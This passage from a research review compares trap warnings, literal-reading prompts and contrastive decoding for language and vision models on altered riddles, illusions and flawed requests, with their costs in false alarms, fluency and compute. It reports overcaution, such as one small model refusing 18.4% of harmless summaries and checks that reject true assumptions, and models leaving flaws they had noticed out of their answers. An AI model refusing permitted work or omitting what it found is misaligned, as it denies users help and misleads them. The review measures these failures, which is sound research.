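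Lenient scoring can hide the harm to ordinary questions, even on a test that mixes well-defined problems with ones that should be rejected. Tian and colleagues gave one point for each correct solution or correct rejection, and half a point for rejecting a well-defined problem. On an equal mix of the two, a program that rejected everything would score 75 out of 100, slightly above the best result they report for such a mix, 74.1.

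Other studies of warnings report results only for altered problems. In *From Blind Solvers to Logical Thinkers*, Rahman, Ye and colleagues (2024) gave models a hint that a problem might be false and unsolvable, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate of detecting faulty problems rose from 33.33% to 95.87%. But all 363 problems were faulty, so a model that always agreed with the hint would have scored 100%.

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Recall*, used prohibitions instead of a hint, telling five open models not to use outside knowledge or make assumptions about missing information. Accuracy on 149 altered puzzles rose by 4.7 to 10.1 points. The same prohibitions could easily harm answers to ordinary questions. A model that obeyed them could not use the fact that a wine bottle holds 750 ml to answer the earlier question about hand luggage.

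### Why the effects differ

No study described here tested the Forced Correct instruction and the MathTrap warning on the same problems, so any explanation of why they reduce performance on ordinary questions by different amounts is partly a guess. The wording is one likely cause, because Forced Correct applies to every word of the problem, whereas the warning raises a single possibility and leaves the model free to read normally. The type of problem probably matters too, because RoR-Bench's puzzles use everyday language that a strict reader can easily object to, while terms like "integer" in MathTrap have exact definitions.

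The warning also tells the model that "no solution" may be right, while Forced Correct seems to suggest the opposite by guaranteeing that nothing is wrong with the problem. Forced Correct still raised o1's score on RoR-Bench's unsolvable problems from 13.75% to 26.88%. When Yan and colleagues added an example of another unsolvable problem, which makes "no solution" an explicit option, o1 reached 41.25% and GPT-4.5 rose from 30.63% to 58.13%. They did not test unaltered problems with that example, so whether it lowers scores on them is unknown.

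The effect on ordinary questions also depends on how well a model follows instructions. With the MathTrap warning, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B gained 18.8 points on altered problems and lost nothing on unaltered ones, while the base version gained 1.3 points and lost 7.5. But a model that follows instructions well can still do worse on ordinary problems when the instruction is too demanding. Gemini 2.0 Pro responded strongly to Forced Correct, as its large gain on altered problems shows, but it also had the worst losses on ordinary ones.

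### Tests from 2026

Newer models still challenge questions too readily when a method tells them to look for errors. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash and several smaller open models on questions with and without false presuppositions, which are mistaken assumptions built into a question. For example, "When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" wrongly assumes that he won more than one. Some methods prompted the model to look for false presuppositions, and others checked each assumption separately before answering.

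In almost all settings, the methods that caught more false presuppositions did worse on ordinary questions. Scores on ordinary questions were highest when the model was asked the question directly, with no warning, and lowest when it was first asked whether the question contained a false presupposition. These scores measure needless corrections, from 1 for wrongly correcting a true assumption to 5 for making no correction, so a wrong answer that corrected nothing could still get a 5.

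To weigh the gains against the losses, the researchers labelled 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found false presuppositions in about 13%. At that rate, asking directly scored best overall. The sample is small, and the share could be higher in fields such as medicine, where users often know less.

The problem is mainly in the checking step. When asked whether each assumption behind a set of cancer questions was true, Gemini 3 Flash correctly rejected 93% of the false ones but accepted only 32.8% of the true ones. It seems to have treated claims it could not confirm as false. Extended reasoning lowered its acceptance of true assumptions to 21.6%. On simpler facts from Wikidata, a public database, the model accepted 74.0% of the true assumptions, and web search raised that only to 76.3%.

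Rewording the question can hurt accuracy on ordinary questions less than adding a warning does. In *Beyond Perception Errors*, Alam (2026) gave finished boards from four games such as tic-tac-toe to 14 vision-language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt contained either the standard rule or an inverse rule, under which three in a row loses. The models' average accuracy at naming the winner was 67.1% with standard rules and 52.5% with inverse rules, compared with 50% for guessing.

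Alam then replaced "winner" and "loser" with the invented labels KAP and POM. Accuracy rose to 63.1% with inverse rules and fell only to 65.4% with standard rules. When the models also reasoned step by step, the new labels raised accuracy by 10 points with inverse rules and lowered it by 0.2 points with standard ones. The benefit nearly disappeared when the prompt explained that KAP meant a favourable outcome. The associations of winning and losing therefore appear to cause much of the error, and they can be removed without telling the model to expect a trap.

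Fine-tuning had a less balanced effect on the same games. Models trained on one rule got better at that rule but did worse on the other than before training. Training on both rules improved results on games that were not in the training data.

In a second experiment, Alam asked the models to count things in altered pictures, such as the legs on an animal with an unusual number of legs. Using neutral wording and flipping the picture upside down together raised accuracy from 11.6% to 20.7%. Alam did not test this combination on unaltered pictures.

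Another option is to give the model the original picture to compare with the altered one. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), this made seven of the eight vision models more accurate. But the extra picture sometimes hurt, especially on questions about whether an object was present. Seeing the object in the original may have strengthened the expectation that it would be in the altered picture too.

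Only some of these studies measured the cost to ordinary inputs. The table includes the riddle experiment by Fascendini and colleagues, which used recent models but gave them no warning.

| Test | What changed | Were unaltered items scored with the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Shwartz and Gonen | Prompts and checks for false presuppositions | Yes, for needless corrections |
| Alam, board games | Invented labels for winner and loser | Yes |
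| Alam, altered pictures | Neutral wording and flipped pictures | No |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There* | Original picture shown beside the altered one | No, only without the change |
| Fascendini and colleagues | Nothing | Scored, but with no instruction to test |

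## How often do models see tricks or alterations that are not there?

To measure the false alarms that a literal-prompt method adds, researchers need to know how many a model raises without it. This baseline varies greatly with the kind of material. In two tests from 2026, models wrongly challenged or declined fewer than 1% of ordinary requests. But in the riddle experiment by Fascendini and colleagues, models found a trick in about half of the riddles that no longer contained one.

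### Riddles without a trick

The changes to the riddles are small. In one original riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and take one each, which is possible because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, so there is no puzzle to solve.

The researchers also gave the riddles to 100 adults, who did better on the altered versions (80.5%) than on the originals (50.5%). The models did the opposite, scoring 50.7% on the altered versions and 84.9% on the originals. People gave trick explanations for only 11.6% of the altered riddles. The comparison on the originals is less fair to people, because the researchers discarded answers from anyone who already knew a riddle but kept the models' answers to riddles the models had memorized.

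The memory effect mentioned earlier comes from a test in which each model received the first 40% of each original riddle and had to continue it word for word. All nine models completed a riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth" (the answer is an echo) almost word for word. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation closer to the real text, its odds of solving the original were 43% higher and its odds of solving the altered version 24% lower.

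The table shows five of the models and the human participants, in percent. The last column gives the researchers' statistical estimates for the models.

| | Accuracy, originals | Accuracy, altered | Originals recited almost exactly | Trick reasoning on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 | 68.4 |
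| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 | 36.0 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | | 11.6 |

A model can memorize a riddle without misreading the altered version. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recited the same share of the originals, yet Opus looked for a trick in most of the altered versions and Gemini in almost none. An average over nine models is therefore a poor baseline for any one of them. The rates might be lower with extended reasoning, which was off in this experiment.

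Some of the altered riddles still invite a trick answer. "What do you call a fly with wings?" sounds like the start of a joke, but the correct answer is "a fly". The scoring partly allowed for this by accepting trick answers that made logical sense. For example, an answer could say that a cowboy's horse was named after the day he arrived, because he could still ride out on a Monday.

The choice of puzzles can also inflate such a rate. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used famous puzzles that people had edited to make them trivial. The editors were instructed to check that large models still gave the original answer, so a high failure rate on their puzzles is partly a result of the instructions. Fascendini and colleagues describe no such check.

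### What literal reading could cost on real riddles

Trick answers to the altered riddles are prior overrides, in which the model follows the familiar riddle instead of the text, so an instruction to read literally should reduce them. The same instruction could lower accuracy on the original riddles. For example, a model that reads "Friday" only as a day would miss that it could be a horse's name. The experiment used the same neutral prompt throughout, so it does not measure this possible loss.

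Without any literal-prompt method, the models took the original riddles literally in 17.3% of their responses. Some of those responses were right because several of the originals have a literal answer (the answer to "What is full of holes but can still hold water?" is a sponge), so the models were probably too literal on fewer than 17% of the originals. People took the originals literally more often than the models did, and more than half of people's errors on them came from doing so.

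The possible benefit also varies by model. A perfect literal-prompt method could raise Claude Opus 4.6's score on the altered riddles by 65 points, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's by only 14. Both models have nearly perfect scores on the original riddles, and overcorrection could lower either one.

### Illusions in pictures that contain none

Vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, make a similar mistake with optical illusions. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tested eight of these models on ten well-known illusions, including the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines appear to have different lengths. For each illusion, Ullman made a look-alike in which the apparent effect was real, such as arrows whose lines plainly differ in length. Nearly every illusion also had a control picture that tested the same judgment in a simpler form.

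GPT-4o, Claude 3 and a Gemini Pro model recognized the real illusions but also reported most of the look-alikes as illusions. The look-alikes are altered inputs, so in these errors the models' prior expectations overrode the input, as with the riddles. The models also described some of the plain controls as illusions, and these errors are actual false alarms. Ullman had included the controls only to check that the models could judge basic properties such as brightness.

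Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, suggest that the cause is training data in which almost every picture that looks like an illusion really is one. In their tests, Google's Gemini Flash models without drawing tools were nearly perfect on real illusions but scored well below chance on modified ones. Drawing tools did not always help. On some pictures with a curved line, the model correctly drew a straight line next to it for comparison, then reported that the curved line was straight.

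Wang and Wang did not test their explanation by changing the training data, and a simpler habit may contribute. *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (2025) found that models also made errors on plain control pictures in which two shapes really differed, and suggests that models may tend to answer "the same" whenever two shapes look alike. This habit would give the right answer for many real illusions and the wrong one for their look-alikes, even if the model had never recognized the illusion.

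A model that relies on familiar answers raises no false alarms on unaltered pictures. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, showed five models 66 unmodified images of familiar subjects, such as the three-striped Adidas logo. All five answered every question correctly. On altered images, such as a logo with a fourth stripe, their average accuracy was 17.05%. The models could have answered the questions about unmodified images from memory, so their perfect score is little evidence of how carefully they looked.

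Closer inspection can cause the opposite error. Image compression slightly changes colors, so two patches that began as the same grey may end up with different values. Wang and Wang report that when a model sampled the colors directly, it sometimes mistook this change for a real difference and concluded that a genuine illusion was not an illusion. They do not report how often.

### Newer vision models

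The latest results suggest that models now falsely report illusions mostly in a few famous figures. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on new drawings of 25 illusions, with extended reasoning off and on. The control drawings left out the elements that create each illusion, such as arrowheads.

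Haiku and Sonnet handled most of the controls well. When a control contained a real 10% difference, such as in line length, Haiku without extended reasoning identified the larger side 77% of the time. Haiku with extended reasoning, and Sonnet with or without it, did so 99% to 100% of the time. This test differs somewhat from Ullman's, whose look-alikes resembled the original illusions more closely.

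For some figures, though, both models nearly always reported an effect that was absent. They called a set of rings a spiral because it resembled the Fraser spiral, a figure whose rings only appear to spiral. They also reported a triangle where the surrounding shapes no longer suggested one, and movement in patterns that people see as still. On the controls for the twelve illusions with yes-or-no questions, the rate of false reports averaged about 42%, but it was at least 94% for four illusions and at most 13% for five others.

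### Ordinary requests

Outside riddles and illusions, false alarms are rare. In *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) tested 11 models as shopping and entertainment assistants. Each model received a user's request along with information about the user and the available items. The researchers wrote the requests in pairs, one ordinary and one with a single flaw. For example, one ordinary request asks whether a restaurant called First Watch will be open for brunch on Sunday, and the supplied opening hours show that it will. The flawed version wrongly states that First Watch is closed on Sundays and asks for another suggestion.

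The main benchmark contains only flawed requests, so the researchers added a test of 400 pairs, each with an ordinary request and a matching flawed one. The 11 models reported a nonexistent flaw in 24 of 4,400 responses to the ordinary requests (0.55%). They caught the real flaw in 2,176 of 4,400 responses to the flawed requests (49.45%).

The exact false-alarm rate is uncertain because three language models judged the responses. On a separate sample of 500 responses to flawed requests, the judges' combined verdict on whether a model had noticed the flaw differed from the human graders' verdict 4.8% of the time. If the judges erred about as often on ordinary requests, a rate measured at 0.55% could be off by several times its own size. The ordinary requests were also unusually tidy because language models wrote them to have one clear answer, whereas real users often leave things out.

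Even a very low false-alarm rate can matter when flawed requests are rare. If 13% of requests were flawed, as in the sample of chatbot questions described earlier, about 93% of the models' objections would be justified. If only 1% were flawed, slightly more than half of the objections would be false.

The models' final answers may also understate how often they suspect a problem. The researchers compared the written reasoning with the answer for seven models. When the reasoning identified a flaw in a flawed request, the answer left it out 26.9% of the time. A warning about flaws could bring more of these justified doubts into the answer, but it might also bring in unjustified doubts about ordinary requests. The 0.55% would not include any unjustified doubts that the models left out of their answers.

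An audit of a much smaller model found a similar false-alarm rate on questions. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the language model Apple provides to app developers, which has about 3 billion parameters and runs on the user's device. It declined only one of 150 answerable questions (0.7%), but confidently made up answers to 69.1% of 110 other questions that contained a false assumption.

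The same model refused to summarize 57 of 310 harmless texts (18.4%), while three other small models refused none. The audit attributes these refusals to the model's guardrails, so they probably have little to do with suspected tricks, though they are still unnecessary for the user. Counting every refusal as a false alarm would give a much higher rate than testing only with factual questions.

Models also rarely reject correct work when they act as judges. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, asked four open models whether the answer to a worked mathematics problem followed from the solution. The models rejected at most 3.3% of the intact solutions. They accepted most solutions with a required step missing, which is sometimes reasonable because a reader can often infer the step.

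| Test | Wrongly challenged or declined | Flaws caught |
|---|---|---|
| RPCBench, 11 models | 0.55% of ordinary requests | 49.45% |
| Apple's on-device model | 0.7% of answerable questions | 30.9% |
| Madiraju's judges, four models | 0% to 3.3% of intact solutions | 1.3% to 22.0% of missing steps |

In all three tests, a low false-alarm rate came with many missed flaws. One of Madiraju's judges raised no false alarms, but it answered "valid" to 148 of 150 items in at least one condition, and a model that never objects would also raise none. These low baselines still help measure overcorrection, because almost any false alarm that appears on these items after a warning must come from the warning.

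### Why riddles and requests differ

The best explanation for the gap is that models respond to a text's form in the way that usually worked in training. They would then invent tricks in texts that look like riddles because such texts nearly always have one. The same habit would lead them to miss flaws in ordinary requests, which nearly always have a straightforward answer.

One could defend this as sensible, since a reader who has only ever seen riddles with tricks should expect another. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the model still fails to check whether the text at hand contains a trick. Both points can be true. Expecting a trick works for most riddles found online, but a test of altered riddles contains only the cases where it fails.

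The explanation rests on comparisons between studies that used different models and scoring. RPCBench counted explicit objections, while the riddle experiment counted trick explanations, which a model can give without objecting to anything. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B took part in both. Gemini gave trick explanations for 3.4% of the altered riddles and Qwen for 41.8%, yet they caught almost the same share of flawed requests (60.0% and 59.0%). If a single habit caused both kinds of error, Gemini should have caught clearly more. Extended reasoning, which Qwen used only in RPCBench, may have raised its score there, but this comparison gives the explanation little support.

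If the explanation is right, telling a model to read literally should make it less likely to look for a trick in an altered riddle, while warning it about traps could make this existing mistake more common. False alarms are already rare on ordinary requests, so most of those that follow a trap warning would be new.

### The same items with and without a warning

Ullman asked about the same pictures again, adding "In the following visual illusion" to the start of each question. Claude 3, GPT-4o and the Gemini model then reported all or nearly all of the look-alikes as illusions and did worse on the plain controls. The other five models changed little, but they had already done poorly without the phrase. The phrase was false for the look-alikes and controls, so the models may have been trusting the user rather than becoming more suspicious. With only ten pictures of each kind, the result shows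 that the effect exists but doesn't give a reliable estimate of its size.

A false statement about a picture can still mislead a newer model. Watanabe falsely told the models that a randomly chosen side of a control picture was slightly larger, then asked which side looked larger. When Sonnet 5.5 named a side, it named the one in the false statement 84% of the time. On the illusions, Sonnet mostly named the side that the illusion favors, even though the statement named the other side.

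Watanabe also warned the models not to be fooled by appearances. This warning reduced the illusion answers on the illusion pictures, especially with extended reasoning, but naming the illusion or stating that the picture was one did not. For the control pictures, the published table gives only results without the warning, so it does not show whether the warning also reduced the false reports of spirals and movement. Watanabe has released all the responses, so others could check.

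In a text-only test, Madiraju told a small Gemma model to label each question as one to answer, ask about or reject before responding. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of contradictory questions that the model correctly rejected fell from 30.0% to 5.0%. The test used one prompt on one model, and the fall in accuracy may include wrong answers as well as false alarms.

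The clearest comparison remains the study of false presuppositions by Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, in which models made the fewest needless corrections when asked a question directly. Their separate fact-checking test shows that asking a model to check assumptions can make these corrections much more common. Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 18 of 116 true assumptions when asked to judge the assumptions behind ordinary questions about cancer. It accepted only eight when the researchers supplied all the reference passages they had collected for each question.

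## What do these methods cost in fluency and computation?

Contrastive decoding can make an answer ramble, end too early or turn into filler, even when the model gets the fact right. It also requires extra computation on every question, including those that needed no correction. Prompt instructions avoid most of that computation, but they can change the length of the answer.

### How contrast moves the end of an answer

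A model ends an answer by choosing a stop token, which competes with every word that could come next. The log-odds formula behind the reversal threshold applies to this choice too. For a continuation token against the stop token, Jiang and colleagues write it as

ℓ(τ) = ℓ_ctx + (τ − 1) · Δ

where ℓ_ctx is the log-odds with the passage and Δ is the amount by which the passage raised them. As before, τ = 1 is ordinary decoding and τ = 2 is CAD at α = 1. If the passage made continuing more likely relative to stopping, Δ is positive and contrast favors a longer answer. If the passage made stopping more likely, Δ is negative and contrast favors a shorter one.

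A supplied passage can easily produce a positive Δ. A passage that contains the answer usually contains more words after it, so once the model has written "Sudan", the rest of that sentence becomes a likelier continuation than it would be without the passage. Suppose the model gives stopping a probability of 0.80 and "has" 0.05 without the passage, but 0.60 and 0.30 with it. Ordinary decoding stops there. At α = 1, the scores are:

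- Stop: 0.60 × (0.60 / 0.80) = 0.45
- "has": 0.30 × (0.30 / 0.05) = 1.80

The model now writes "has", as it would at any α above one third. Stopping after "Sudan has" makes little sense, so the model keeps copying.

### Three failures on questions with nothing to correct

The clearest evidence comes from the agreement items in TriState-Bench, where the model knows the answer and the passage confirms it. The table shows exact-match scores in percent for three base models, and the last column gives F1, a more lenient measure.

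| Model | τ = 0.75 | τ = 1 (ordinary) | τ = 1.25 | τ = 1.5 | τ = 2 | F1 at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 81.75 | 64.75 | 41.50 | 30.50 | 21.25 | 37.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.00 | 86.00 | 73.50 | 60.25 | 36.25 | 56.18 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.75 | 82.75 | 83.75 | 73.25 | 25.00 | 27.51 |

The three models failed differently. Llama3-8B kept copying past the answer, as in the pyramid question above. Qwen2.5-7B stopped too soon, cutting "Greenland shark" to "Greenland" and "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander". Mistral-7B produced rows of underscores, the bare word "Instructions:" and website boilerplate, including a copyright notice dated 2019.

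The F1 scores fit these descriptions. Qwen2.5-7B's F1 is 20 points above its exact-match score at τ = 2, because answers like "Greenland" get partial credit. Mistral-7B's is only 2.5 points higher, since underscores share no words with any answer. The run-on answer is probably the least harmful of the three for users, because they can still find "Sudan" at the start of a copied sentence but can't identify Fleming from "Alexander" alone.

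The models also differ in the contrast strength at which the damage appears. Llama3-8B lost 23 points at α = 0.25 (τ = 1.25). Mistral-7B gained a point at that setting but then lost nearly 59 as α rose to 1, a drop that testing only at low contrast strength would have missed.

Instruction tuning does not reliably prevent the loss. Under CAD at α = 1, the tuned Mistral-7B fell from 80.00% to 59.25% on these items, a much smaller drop than the base model's. But the tuned Llama2-13B fell from 73.00% to 25.20%, while the base model fell only from 93.75% to 72.50%.

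Jiang and colleagues think Qwen2.5-7B stops early because its prior strongly favors stop tokens and contrast amplifies that prior. But under their formula, contrast pushes down whatever the prior favors. An early stop therefore requires the passage to have raised the odds of stopping, for instance by mentioning Greenland on its own. Comparing the stop token's probability with and without the passage would show the cause.

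Their account of Mistral-7B is easier to reconcile with the formula, because CAD has no plausibility constraint to keep very unlikely tokens from being selected. Adding such a constraint might have removed some of the filler, though a row of underscores after "Answer:" may be likely enough to satisfy it.

### Summaries

Longer texts need other measures, and each is incomplete. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary that uses different words can score low. BERT-P compares the meanings of words instead of their spelling, but it also depends on the reference. AlignScore estimates whether the source document supports the summary, without using a reference.

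Wang and colleagues applied all three to summaries by Llama3-70B. CNN-DM and XSum consist of news articles, and the task in TofuEval is to summarize one topic in a conversation such as a council meeting. For CAD, α was 0.5.

| Dataset | Measure | Greedy decoding | CAD | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-DM | ROUGE-L | 24.93 | 24.76 | 25.42 |
| CNN-DM | BERT-P | 95.41 | 94.45 | 94.91 |
| CNN-DM | AlignScore | 91.44 | 91.01 | 94.97 |
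| XSum | ROUGE-L | 14.36 | 14.59 | 14.91 |
| XSum | BERT-P | 94.05 | 93.65 | 94.29 |
| XSum | AlignScore | 85.28 | 84.34 | 85.81 |
| TofuEval | AlignScore | 76.66 | 83.93 | 85.07 |

On the news articles, CAD changed every score by less than one point. On TofuEval, it raised AlignScore by 7 points, and by 12 points for topics the conversation covered only briefly. These results are far milder than the losses on short answers, likely in part because α was lower and because a few surplus words hardly affect the score of a long summary.

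The gain on TofuEval may overstate the improvement, because copied text also scores well on AlignScore. In one published example, the model had to summarize a council meeting's discussion of the 2016 fiscal year. With CAD, it repeated a line of the transcript almost word for word, then continued the transcript with an invented speech in which the city manager introduced himself. The first half of that output is faithful to the source, but no part of the output is a summary. TofuEval has no reference summaries, so ROUGE-L and BERT-P could not detect the problem there.

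Tuning a method's strength on a single measure can also make the prose worse. Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, ran CAD on passages that contradict what a model learned in training, and chose α = 2 because it performed best on their test questions. An answer counted as a success if it conveyed the passage's claim without denying it, so a stronger contrast can score higher even if it makes the wording clumsy or broken.

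### Open-ended writing

Contrast can also improve prose when the model writes badly without it. In *Breaking the Likelihood Trap*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B continue Wikipedia texts, and its output was very repetitive without their method, VCM. VCM subtracts a general prior, taken from the model's predictions with an almost empty prompt, and penalizes recently used words. One of their measures, MAUVE, compares a collection of generated texts with a collection written by people. VCM raised the average MAUVE score across nine sampling methods from 2.21 to 14.04.

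Most of that gain reflects the poor starting point. LLaMA-3-8B scored 84.07 on the same task with one common sampling method, and VCM raised this only to 86.62. The penalty on repeated words also makes it hard to say how much of either gain came from the contrast. The adjustment could be strong for open-ended writing but had to be weak for mathematics.

MAUVE has known weaknesses as a measure of quality. *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022) found that MAUVE ranked contrastive search, a separate method that discourages repetition, below almost every alternative, although human judges had preferred it. MAUVE also does not check facts, and Ding and colleagues caution that text can become more varied and remain fluent while making unsupported claims.

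The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure. Many long-form tests compare contrastive decoding with random sampling, which sometimes picks less likely words. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) adds greedy decoding to such a comparison for image captions. The figures give the percentage of LLaVA-v1.5-7B's captions that mention an object not in the picture.

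| Decoding | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 |
| Sampling with contrast against a distorted image (VCD) | 57.2 |
| Sampling with the plausibility constraint only | 53.4 |
| Sampling with contrast against weakened image data (SID) | 51.8 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 |

Greedy decoding also did best on the other two models. When Bendre and colleagues replaced VCD's contrast with random noise of similar size, the rate fell from 57.2% to 51.4%. These results support the earlier point that an apparent gain may come from the plausibility constraint, which moves the output closer to greedy decoding. This objection does not apply to the summaries of Wang and colleagues, who used greedy decoding as their baseline.

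### Why every answer token costs two passes

For each answer token, the model makes a forward pass (one full calculation through its layers) on each of the two prompts. Contrastive decoding combines the resulting scores, picks a token, and adds it to both texts. Neither run can continue until that token has been picked, so the two runs must advance together.

Each run also needs its own memory. A model saves intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token it has read, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at each step. These results depend on the earlier text, so the same answer token has different keys and values in the two runs, and the model keeps a second cache, as *Less is More* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains.

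Consider a 4,000-token passage, a 50-token question and a 200-token answer. CAD's second prompt contains only the question.

| | Ordinary decoding | CAD | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens read | 4,050 | 4,100 | 1.2% |
| Answer-token computations | 200 | 400 | 100% |
| Tokens in the caches at the end | 4,250 | 4,500 | 5.9% |

The second prompt adds very little text to process, but generating the answer takes twice the computation. Generation is usually slower per token than processing the prompt, because a model can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel but must generate the answer one token at a time.

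This case requires little extra memory. *Revisiting the Shape Convention of Transformer Language Models* (2026) gives the size of a cache at 16-bit precision as 4LSd/g bytes, where L is the number of layers, S the number of stored tokens, d the width of the attention mechanism and g a compression factor. For a model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and fourfold compression, the main cache takes about 557 MB and the second 33 MB. If the model has 8 billion parameters, its weights take about 16 GB.

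Those savings depend on removing the long part of the prompt. Prior-aware decoding, the method of Douglas and colleagues, removes the task description and keeps the data. With a 50-token instruction and a 4,000-token document, the second prompt would be 4,000 tokens long, which would nearly double both the number of prompt tokens the model processes and the size of the cache. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) describes a similar increase for another method, which replaces some words in the second run with placeholders and so needs a second cache as large as the first.

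### Measured time and memory

In principle, a second pass could increase generation time by well under 100%. *CoMem* (2026) finds that generation speed is often limited by how fast the hardware can load the cache from memory, and that the time per token rises with the length of the prompt. The second cache in the worked case is short, so it loads quickly. A server that processes both runs together can also load the model's weights once for both.

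Contrast within one model nevertheless roughly doubles decoding time in published measurements. *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts* (2024) reports that CAD and its own adaptive method take twice as long as greedy decoding, and that MICD, which also uses an irrelevant passage, takes three times as long. *IHDec* (2026) reports about twice the waiting time for its own method but only 1% to 6% more memory, because the method's runs share a cache.

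Ding and colleagues timed two alternatives to running the full model twice. The original form of contrastive decoding uses a much smaller model for the comparison, and VCM calculates its general prior once and reuses it.

| Method | Second set of predictions | Time compared with ordinary decoding |
|---|---|---|
| CAD | Same model, without the passage | 2× |
| MICD | Same model, also with an irrelevant passage | 3× |
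| *IHDec* | Same model, with a shared cache | About 2× |
| Original contrastive decoding | Much smaller model | 1.43× to 1.62× |
| VCM | Calculated once in advance | 1.01× to 1.02× |

The small model slowed decoding more than its size suggests. On the Wikipedia texts, it added 62% to the time per token, although it had only 0.6 billion parameters and the main model had 8 billion. Counts of arithmetic operations can therefore understate the delay. *DoubtLess* (2026) estimates that two passes through a 0.6-billion-parameter model add about 4% to the operations of a 32-billion-parameter model, but the increase in running time could be larger.

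### Cheaper forms of contrast

VCM's fixed prior adds almost no computation, but it cannot replace CAD's second run because it records only which words are common in general. In the alphabet task, the method has to account for the model's tendency to predict D after "A B C", and a prior from an almost empty prompt does not capture that tendency.

Applying the contrast to fewer tokens also saves computation. Yang and colleagues apply it only where the model is uncertain about the next token, as measured by the entropy of its ordinary predictions. They temporarily append "OUTPUT ERROR" to the text and compare the resulting predictions with the ordinary ones. Because this second run only adds words, it can reuse the main cache. CAD can't do this because its second run removes the passage, and the cached results for a question that follows the passage already reflect it.

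Applying contrast at fewer tokens also did less harm. With Qwen3-32B, applying it at every token (equivalent to α = 0.5) lowered the average score on general, coding and science benchmarks from 88.67% to 86.02%, while applying it only at the most uncertain 13.1% of tokens raised the average to 89.67%. However, contrast at every token helped a weaker model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, whose score rose from 61.70% to 65.19%.

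Uncertainty is a poor signal for prior override, though. A model that is confident in the familiar answer has low entropy, so the contrast would not switch on where it is most needed. The filter also would not always protect a right answer. In the weekday example, the entropy is about 0.75, which exceeds one of the thresholds Yang and colleagues tested (0.5), so the contrast would still apply to Thursday and Friday.

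The adaptive methods described earlier do not save this computation. AdaCAD compares both distributions at each step to set α, so it needs the second run even when α is close to zero. NWCAD rarely used its contrast, but it also needed both runs to determine when to apply it.

For image models, SID's second run reuses the early layers and repeats only the later ones with a small part of the image data. Bendre and colleagues describe this as requiring less computation than a full second pass.

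### What an instruction costs

An instruction doesn't require a second run of the model, and even a 50-token warning would add only about 1% to the model's reading in the worked case. Most of the added computation comes from any extra text the model writes in response, because each additional answer token requires another full step. If a warning about traps led the model to spend 200 more tokens checking the question, the number of answer tokens would double. This could delay the answer more than contrastive decoding would, since the two passes in contrastive decoding can run in parallel.

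In *DoubtLess*, telling a 32-billion-parameter model to be concise cut its average time on 14 problems by 12%, from 156.2 to 137.5 seconds. The study's own method, which uses a contrast to shorten the model's reasoning, took 119.4 seconds. It needs extra passes for each token, so the shorter output saved more time than those passes added.

An instruction to read literally or look for traps would probably lengthen the output, but published timings for such instructions seem to be lacking. The effect on length probably varies by model, as the effect on accuracy did. Methods that check each assumption behind a question before answering use even more computation, because the model must also generate the checks.

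Most of this extra computation goes to questions that need no correction. The share is 99% in the earlier example, where 10 of 1,000 questions are altered and the method corrects 6. If answers average 200 tokens, contrastive decoding adds 200,000 token computations, or about 33,000 for each corrected answer. A warning that lengthens every answer by 100 tokens would add about 17,000 for each corrected answer.

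### Access to the logits

The need for logits also rules out many commercial models. Wang and colleagues name GPT-4, and Jiang and colleagues name Claude. Even where logits are available, the technique is uncommon. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that systems for running language models have not widely adopted classifier-free guidance, a closely related method that began in image generation.

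Partial access to token probabilities helps only in some cases. When Douglas and colleagues tested OpenAI models, the company's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. The token that matters most may be missing from either the list produced with the instruction or the one produced without it. In the earlier quotation example, "heavy" had a probability of 20% with the instruction and 0.01% without it, so it would probably not be in the top five without the instruction. The user would know that its probability had risen but could not calculate by how much.

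Longer answers also require more requests when a user combines the scores outside the provider's system, because the user has to request one token at a time for each prompt. The 200-token answer in the worked case would take 400 requests. If each request sent the full text so far, they would total about 860,000 input tokens, compared with 4,050 for a single ordinary request. A provider that stores repeated prompts could reduce the computation needed to process them.

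## Does a method detect alterations better, or only suspect them more often?

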